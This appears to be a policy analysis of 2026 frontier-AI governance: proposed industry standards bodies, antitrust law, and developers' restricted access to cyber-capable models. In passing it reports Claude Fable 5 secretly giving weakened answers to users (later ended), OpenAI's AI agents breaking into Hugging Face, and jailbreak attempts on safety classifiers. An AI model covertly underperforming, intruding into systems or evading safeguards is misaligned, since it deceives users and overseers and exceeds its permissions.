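Hassabis would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores, not by its training computation or its developer's revenue. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Benchmarks would cover some models that compute thresholds miss, since a model distilled from a stronger one can score nearly as well with little training computation. But developers would not know a model's scores until they had paid to train it, whereas they can estimate its training computation beforehand.

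The exemption's value to start-ups depends on how the body updates its benchmarks. If the threshold rises with the best models, a company that stays a year behind the leaders will always be exempt, even if its model can do everything that made last year's leading models dangerous. If the threshold stays at the level where models become dangerous, more companies will lose the exemption every year. Hassabis wants regular updates that "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which suggests a rising threshold, favouring smaller competitors over safety.

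The leading developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret tests later, so developers can't tune their models to the questions. Until then, the companies it consulted would know more about the tests than a newcomer.

Hassabis wants the tests to check, among other things, that models reason in words people can read. This is a good safety practice because people can then look for signs of deception. But it prescribes a design, as the electrical code did when it listed the permitted kinds of conduit. A company that found another safe way for models to reason would have to persuade a body funded by its competitors to accept it.

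*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly supported the proposal, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk cautiously praised it. Even Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct federal regulation. His view is hard to reconcile with his warning about approval queues, because the mandatory stage could create one and Hassabis sets no deadline for a decision.

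According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favours a federal agency with the power to block releases from the outset, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary tests. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary stage but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory, along with independent audits.

### The stalled White House order

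Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026 and said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the SEC would supervise the new body.

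The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen the administration's draft executive order, which called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. By 28 August the order had reportedly stalled, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*. The White House was also considering a milder alternative, a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

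Reports disagree about how far Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the plan. He spoke to Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) cites a senior White House official who said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but wanted the body's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. Gold's account suggests that Meta expected to lose from any such body, while the official's account suggests that Meta cared most about who would run it.

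*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang also has a commercial interest, because developers that train fewer models need fewer chips. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

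The opposition therefore removed government supervision from the plan without stopping it. This is a poor result for competitors who feared that the leading developers would write the rules, because a purely private body leaves more decisions to those developers, whom a federal agency could have overruled.

Hess reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies. Such a ban would protect American developers from competition far more than a set of common tests would.

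### What the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do

The three companies began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly urged AI developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeated the report without having verified it.

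By 李's account, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily
- deciding which auditing organisations and individual auditors are qualified.

Incident reporting is the least likely of these tasks to keep rivals out, because reports cost little to write and a company with no serious incidents has little to report. It could also improve safety quickly by letting developers whose models share a weakness learn from one another's failures.

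The rules on voluntary promises are more likely to favour the leaders. If SAFA starts from what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised, those companies will have done much of the work of complying before the standard exists. A rival with a different kind of model would have to copy their procedures or argue that its own are equivalent.

Deciding who qualifies as an auditor could matter even more than setting the tests. If SAFA approved only a few auditors, they could charge high prices and would probably serve their largest customers first. A start-up with a safe model and enough money for an audit could then still wait months for a qualified auditor. Published criteria would help if any competent auditor could meet them.

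The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has enough resources to test increasingly complex models. Leaving the tests to CAISI would keep confidential information about a company's model away from a body that its competitors run. It would also expose the tests to politics. Kahn notes that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

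Independent leadership could make SAFA more credible. Candidates for its top posts reportedly include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano. The sources cautioned that some of these people had not been formally approached.

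Even well-qualified advisers may have conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR might want to qualify as an auditor. SAFA could handle both problems by strictly barring people from decisions that affect their own organisations.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

SAFA had not settled who could join or how. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations, though they could be later if their models reached a capability threshold. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for measuring this.

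These developers would save money by staying out of the first round, but they could lose influence. A company that enters in the third year must meet standards that others have spent two years shaping around their own products. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers little say. Hassabis's original plan gave open-source representatives a place on the board, but nothing reported about SAFA confirms that they will have one.

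Gomez, the head of Cohere, calls the leading American developers a "cartel" acting in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. The charge is premature, since SAFA has not excluded anyone or fixed any price. But his complaint about who writes the rules is reasonable. Companies that expect to be regulated later should have a vote while the rules are being written, especially on how to test models whose weights anyone can download.

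As Stan points out, no one has reported what SAFA could do to a developer that breaks its rules. A private body can discipline its members, for example by publishing their failures or expelling them, but it can't stop an outsider from releasing a model unless a government gives it that power.

Customers and insurers could still make membership hard to avoid. Hovenkamp notes in The Monopoly Problem that insurance companies often join standard-setting organisations, and sometimes refuse to insure products that don't meet the standard. If insurers treated AI the same way, a hospital might turn down an uncertified model because it could have to bear the cost of an accident itself. The developer would then lose the sale even though SAFA had no legal authority over it.

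An agreement with the White House could also extend SAFA's influence beyond its members. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the end of September 2026. The commitment calls for stronger internal controls and independent audits. If SAFA decided which auditors were qualified, Meta and xAI might have to meet their commitment using auditors approved by their competitors' organisation.

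The joint commitment is voluntary for now, though the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law requiring audits would leave room for rival auditing schemes unless it accepted only SAFA's auditors, in which case a developer's ability to stay in business would depend on a private decision.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

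FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit body funded by its members' fees.

The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Compulsory membership prevents a dishonest broker from escaping the rules by resigning. It also lets FINRA bar brokers from most brokerage business by refusing or expelling them, so the Act includes safeguards on this power.

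FINRA must give its members fair representation and divide its fees equitably among them, and its rules may not burden competition more than the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act require. The SEC reviews those rules and can overturn a punishment or a refusal of membership. FINRA's by-laws also reserve three board seats for small firms, which have no more than 150 registered staff, and three for firms with 500 or more. Small firms can still be outvoted, but they hear about a costly rule before it takes effect and can explain how it would affect them.

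| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Voluntary at first, later compulsory for frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Seats for smaller competitors | Three for small brokers | Some for open-source representatives, none specifically for small firms | Not reported |
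| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for models that fail | Not reported |

SAFA therefore resembles FINRA mostly in the idea of self-regulation. Because membership is voluntary, SAFA is less dangerous to competitors than FINRA would be without the SEC. But voluntary membership would protect them less if insurers, customers or a new law made SAFA's approval necessary, and a rival that SAFA treated badly would have no equivalent of the SEC to turn to.

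Evidence that FINRA drives out small brokers is suggestive at best. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Fixed compliance costs probably contributed, since a firm with ten brokers still has to keep records and supervise its staff. But firms also merged, competition cut commissions, and some brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate. The total number of firms cannot separate these causes. That would require comparing similar firms that faced different FINRA costs.

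The complaints Kahn collects are that FINRA is lenient towards large brokers. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some of them find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that in its view deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk brokers. FINRA had labelled none in its first year with the power to do so. SLCG's clients may benefit from such criticism, but it based the count on public records that others can check.

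Lenient penalties can protect large companies. Suppose full compliance costs $20 million a year and a company that ignores the rule can expect a $5 million fine. A large company saves $15 million by breaking the rule, while a start-up may not survive the fine or the loss of customers that follows. SAFA would need penalties that grow with a company's size, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree to face the largest ones.

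In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that policymakers need the developers' expertise, but holds that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It wants a government authority to set mandatory standards instead. Gomez fears that the leading developers will make the rules too hard for others, while ARI fears that they will make them too easy for themselves. Both could happen if SAFA demanded expensive paperwork but rarely rejected a leading developer's model.

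### How government supervision changes the antitrust risk

SEC supervision also affects what brokers' self-regulators may lawfully do to competitors. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a nonmember broker in Texas. It gave him no hearing and refused to say why. The Supreme Court held that the Exchange had violated antitrust law, because its duty to police its members did not justify cutting off a rival without basic fairness, and the SEC had no power to review the Exchange's decision.

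The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). Members of the Exchange charged fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing. But Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had used it, so the Court held that antitrust law did not apply.

Under these cases, a government-supervised body of AI developers might win protection from antitrust suits that SAFA, as reported, could not expect. But customers paid fixed brokerage commissions for decades under SEC supervision, until the SEC abolished them in 1975. An excluded rival can complain to a supervisor, but if the supervisor approves of a restraint, customers may have no remedy in court.

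Without supervision, SAFA would face the same antitrust law as the bodies that wrote the boiler and electrical codes. The 2004 Act on standards organisations might protect SAFA from triple damages if its procedures were open and balanced, but it would not protect the founders. SAFA may not meet the balance condition, because its three founding companies compete with nearly everyone the standard might cover.

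### Common tests and a joint slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development. The Straits Times reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the sentiment. Less than two weeks later, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan.

The essay appeared three days before OpenAI confirmed the standards plan. Antitrust law treats the two differently, although people often discuss them as one project. Any developer may decide on its own to slow down, and competitors may usually agree on how to test for a danger. An agreement among competitors to develop or release less is much riskier because it limits output, as a cartel does.

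The companies might want such an agreement for good or bad reasons. Suppose two developers each spend $4 billion a year on new models. If only one cuts its spending to $2 billion, it saves $2 billion but loses $3 billion in profit as customers move to its rival, leaving it $1 billion worse off. If both make the same cut and neither gains an advantage, customers have no better alternative, and each developer is $2 billion better off. A developer that sincerely fears its next model would therefore lose money by slowing down alone, but the agreement would be just as profitable for two developers with no such fear.

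Hovenkamp rejects a bare agreement to restrain innovation, arguing that profit-seeking companies "cannot be trusted" to choose the best pace for society and would probably choose one that is much too slow. He adds that American courts have generally not supported such agreements, though a powerful enough threat might change their minds.

Courts have been particularly wary of competitors' claims that competition itself is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that claim under the rule of reason because it was not about a benefit to competition. AI developers who argued that racing each other was too dangerous would face the same objection, even if they were right about the danger.

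Hovenkamp prefers a "properly constructed" standard-setting organisation to legislation or lawsuits. He thinks legislatures must satisfy too many interest groups and react too slowly to a fast-changing technology, while lawsuits come only after the harm. A standards body can set objective requirements in advance, and its members may agree not to deploy a product it has identified as unsafe. Hovenkamp treats the steel companies' packed vote and the false reading of the boiler code as examples of what courts will not accept from such a body.

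A safety standard can also slow development, so the two requests aren't always easy to tell apart. A rule against releasing a model until it passes a test for biological weapons will delay some releases. The delay ends when the developer fixes the problem, so competitors still have a reason to find safer methods first. A limit of one new model a year for each developer gives them no such reason. One way to judge SAFA's rules is to ask whether a company that passed every test could release its model the next day.

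Hassabis's proposal includes both kinds of rule. His body would test models and could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if it thought one necessary. Federal oversight would have given the public some check on that decision. A privately run SAFA that took on the same role would be much closer to the agreement Hovenkamp opposes.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused and others did not, Meta or a Chinese developer could catch up, so a joint slowdown would not automatically give the leaders a moat. The leaders would then have a strong reason to end the pause or extend it to everyone. Extending it would make the pause safer, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a follower builds it, but it would also keep the companies in their current order. This conflict between safety and competition is harder to resolve than a dispute over the price of audits, and a private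 body made up of the leading companies is badly placed to resolve it.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

The case for an antitrust exemption is that fear of lawsuits deters useful joint work, as Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Joint testing could find a weakness before criminals do, but a company's lawyers may advise against it if the law is uncertain and damages are tripled.

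Most of the antitrust experts who responded in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) did not support an antitrust exemption for AI developers. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that developers do not need an exemption but would benefit from guidance from the antitrust agencies. At least one respondent accepted an exemption or guidance for "any explicit coordination". The published answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no tally, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

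One respondent warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies accept any loss of competition in exchange for safety, because companies could then ask them to weigh every other social goal too. That respondent also preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, and the technology may look very different in a year.

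Some respondents suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. SAFA's founders could submit their draft rules on membership, testing and auditors before the launch. The letter would protect them less than an exemption because it would not stop private lawsuits. But the risk that an excluded competitor could sue, as Carlon did over plastic conduit, would give the founders a reason to treat competitors fairly from the start.

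## Restricted models and the terms AI developers set for partners

Anthropic and OpenAI already decide which companies may use their models for advanced security work, although the standards body they are planning with Google has not yet approved or refused anyone. There is a good safety reason to limit a model that finds software flaws, since it can help people fix them or exploit them. But the developer also gets to choose which banks, software makers and security firms receive the model first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models.

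A developer may restrict a model because it is dangerous, because there isn't enough computing power to serve everyone, or because a customer is also a competitor. A safety limit should depend on what the user could do with the model, and a capacity limit on how much the user consumes. Capacity limits should also ease as new chips arrive. If access depends instead on who owns the customer or what it sells, the reason is probably competitive.

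### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to be as capable soon and wanted makers of important software to fix their flaws first.

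The eleven partners that got access at the launch were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared them equally. Once they had used the credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

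Many organisations with a strong claim to the model did not get it. The US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, was not given access, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Reuters reported that very few banks in Britain had access, most of them British operations of US lenders. Germany's chief banking supervisor urged the European Commission and EU governments to ask for access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

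In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House objected on grounds of security and computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials including David Sacks believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors (The Decoder, *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), so by its own account it was not keeping the group small for lack of capacity.

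On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how much harm an attack on them could cause is a sensible way to ration a scarce defensive tool, but it favours companies that are already large. A new security firm with 50 customers could not qualify on that basis, while two companies it would compete with, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had been using the model since April or earlier.

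There is little sign that Anthropic chose partners to protect its own position in AI. Google and Microsoft got access even though they build competing models. Anthropic also gained nothing from refusing a German bank, which would have been a paying customer. The competitive harm was mainly in other markets, among banks and security companies.

### Whether Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic said

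Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit (turning a known flaw into a working attack), two skills that Anthropic's announcement mentioned together.

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had looked at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement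 on simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

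Attackers need exploits most, so Epoch's review supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. The review also suggests that the companies left out lost less than they feared, because defenders mostly need to find flaws and could already do that well with models on general sale. They still missed some benefits, since Mythos Preview usually raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves the time of expensive staff. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high prices and shifting access rules made it nearly impossible for small companies to use the most advanced American models consistently.

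### Nine weeks from restricted preview to general sale

Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, used separate AI systems called classifiers to detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, had no such block on cybersecurity work. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a job that used a million of each cost $60, compared with $150 on Mythos Preview.

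The timing of the release gives grounds for suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough for one. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its stock market listing just over a week before the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

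A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic delayed the release to work on safeguards. The June announcement had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Those released with Fable 5 were strong but crude, blocking most questions about biology and chemistry, for example. Outside testers hoping for a reward spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards across the board, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The delay also cost Anthropic nine weeks of sales of its best model, which is hard to explain if the aim was to shut out competitors.

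Limited computing capacity did affect ordinary subscribers. Anthropic included Fable 5 in their plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay by use until the company had more computing power. This is consistent with its earlier statement about Glasswing, since 70 companies need far less computing power than the general public.

The general release separated the dangerous uses from the rest, so a law firm or a game studio no longer had to wait for a decision about the risk of hacking. Security companies still needed Anthropic's approval. In December 2026, Mythos 5.2 was available only to vetted organisations, although Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy.

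### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which OpenAI published a week after the Glasswing announcement, announced the expansion of its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it planned to automate, and argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it first released its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

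By August the programme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. The version in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, answered 2%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95%. Admission to the lower tier therefore made almost no difference for advanced work, and OpenAI's openness should be judged by who gets into the upper tier.

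OpenAI also let companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into products and services for their customers. Three of these five were also Glasswing launch partners. Large vendors may well be the easiest to vet and the quickest to reach many customers, but a smaller competitor now has to compete with products that contain models from both developers. OpenAI had its own reason for caution, since it was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

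### Bans on building a competing model

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban. Anthropic's ban clearly has a competitive purpose, because without it a rival could use distillation to cheaply copy abilities that Anthropic spent a great deal to develop. Customers can't avoid the restriction by switching to OpenAI, but many open-weight models don't have one.

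With Fable 5, Anthropic began to enforce part of the ban inside the model and gave a safety reason for it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, quotes the original text of the system card, the safety document published with the model. When a user asked for help with frontier model development, such as the systems used to train a large model, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

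Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman reported. Anthropic apologised and ended the deception by making the restriction visible, but it kept the ban. Blocked requests now go openly to a weaker model or receive a refusal.

The safety argument is that Fable 5 could speed up developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the revised system card that it was still unsure how severe this risk was. The argument would justify refusing help to careless developers, but the classifiers react to the subject of a request, so a rival with excellent safeguards gets the same refusal as one with none. Anthropic's own staff can still use its models to build the next one. The evidence therefore supports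 a competitive motive at least as well as a safety one. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that both motives may be present and considers either legitimate.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build applications that competed with its own. The comparison gets the type of restriction right but exaggerates its effect. Windows had a near-monopoly, whereas an AI developer refused by Anthropic can still write its own training code, as every frontier developer did until recently. The restriction will matter more as AI models do more of the work of building AI.

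### Windsurf, OpenAI and outside coding tools

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, a start-up, made a coding tool that let programmers choose among AI models. Its chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. He also said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

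Nobody offered a safety reason. The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf was the customer that lost access. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf in July and announced that the tool had full access to Claude again. The fact that access changed with the expected owner is strong evidence of a competitive reason. A supplier may reasonably decline to serve its main rival, but Windsurf lost access before OpenAI owned it, and five days is very little time to replace a product's most important component.

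Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August, WIRED reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in breach of the ban on building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry and helped improve safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception matters more to the public than the ban, because without such an exception a developer could use its terms to stop competitors from testing its safety claims.

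In early 2026 Anthropic also stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions in outside tools such as OpenCode and, from April, OpenClaw. Customers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid per token. Anthropic cited capacity, because it had priced subscriptions for people who stop to read and think, not for agents that run all day. It also said its own tool, Claude Code, reused earlier computation more efficiently.

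Suppose a $200 monthly subscription covers work that would cost $1,000 at the per-token price. A programmer would pay $200 to do that work in Claude Code and $1,000 to do it in a competitor's tool. AT&T similarly charged for connecting other companies' telephones. Limited capacity is a good reason to restrict heavy use, but Anthropic could have set the same limit on computing cost for every tool. A limit that depends on who made the tool also protects Claude Code from competition.

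### Certified partners

Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 for consultancies and other companies that help businesses adopt its models. It committed $100 million to training, technical support and joint marketing, and introduced a certification exam. Membership is free, so the barrier to entry for consultants is low. The programme's purpose is mainly commercial, since people trained on Claude are likely to recommend it. The programme would become more restrictive if banks or hospitals began to require certified consultants.

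Approval to sell security products is a much more valuable certification. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which opened in its present form in October 2026, a security company that qualifies for internal use must apply again for each service or product it wants to sell. The company's staff may use Claude and give customers the finished results, or the company may sell a defensive product in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

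These limits have a sound safety reason. If a reseller's customers could prompt the model freely, a criminal could get access by becoming a customer. But Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code, suggests patches and now runs on Mythos 5.2, so it decides whether and when competing products may use the same model. No public evidence shows that it has refused a competitor to protect its own product, and it aims to decide such applications in about a week. Comparing how long competing and non-competing products waited for a decision would be a useful check.

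### The Pentagon and the cost of Anthropic's safety terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer losing business over its safety terms. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Talks collapsed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. It then made new deals with other frontier AI companies.

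Anthropic went to court rather than drop these two terms when keeping them risked losing a major customer. A company that used safety terms only to gain an advantage would have dropped them. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

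The appeals court's concern also applies to civilian customers. A bank or security firm that builds on Claude depends on a supplier that can change or withdraw the model, as Windsurf discovered.

Restricting Mythos Preview may have helped Anthropic recover some of its government business. Agencies began testing the model despite the dispute, and by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let them get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon case shows that Anthropic accepted real losses to keep its limits on military use. It is much weaker evidence of the motive for the ban on competing models, which carries no comparable losses.

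### What fair access would require

Applicants first need to know the criteria. Glasswing began with a list of partners that Anthropic had chosen, and organisations spent the next two months lobbying for a place. The rules published in October are far better:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main use | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | None by default | Two days |
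| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Small firms can also meet the criteria. A testing company can qualify for the Red Team tier with one recognised credential, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without one, it can instead qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable for access to a tool that can break into computers.

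Deadlines matter because a start-up may lose a contract while it waits. Anthropic's targets are short but not binding, and demand has already delayed Red Team decisions. A developer could publish its waiting times and, when it misses a deadline, give the applicant a reason and a new date. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be too dangerous for an attack tool. The developer should also give notice, perhaps 90 days, before ending a customer's access for commercial reasons, but remain free to stop suspected misuse at once.

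The restriction also needs regular review. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Once a comparable model is on general sale without safeguards, restricting the original model does little to stop attackers but still hinders the defenders who can't get it.

The October rules are weakest on appeals. An applicant that Anthropic turns down may apply again with better evidence after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A short written reason and a review by someone outside the sales and product teams would catch honest mistakes, but they would not satisfy a company that competes with Claude Security, because the reviewer would still work for Anthropic.

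Government is the obvious alternative and already helps Anthropic review applications for the Specialized tier, but its record in June was poor. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, which forced the company to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that every other model it tested, including some from competitors, could produce the same demonstration exploit. The company trained a better classifier and restored Fable 5. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of government-approved organisations.

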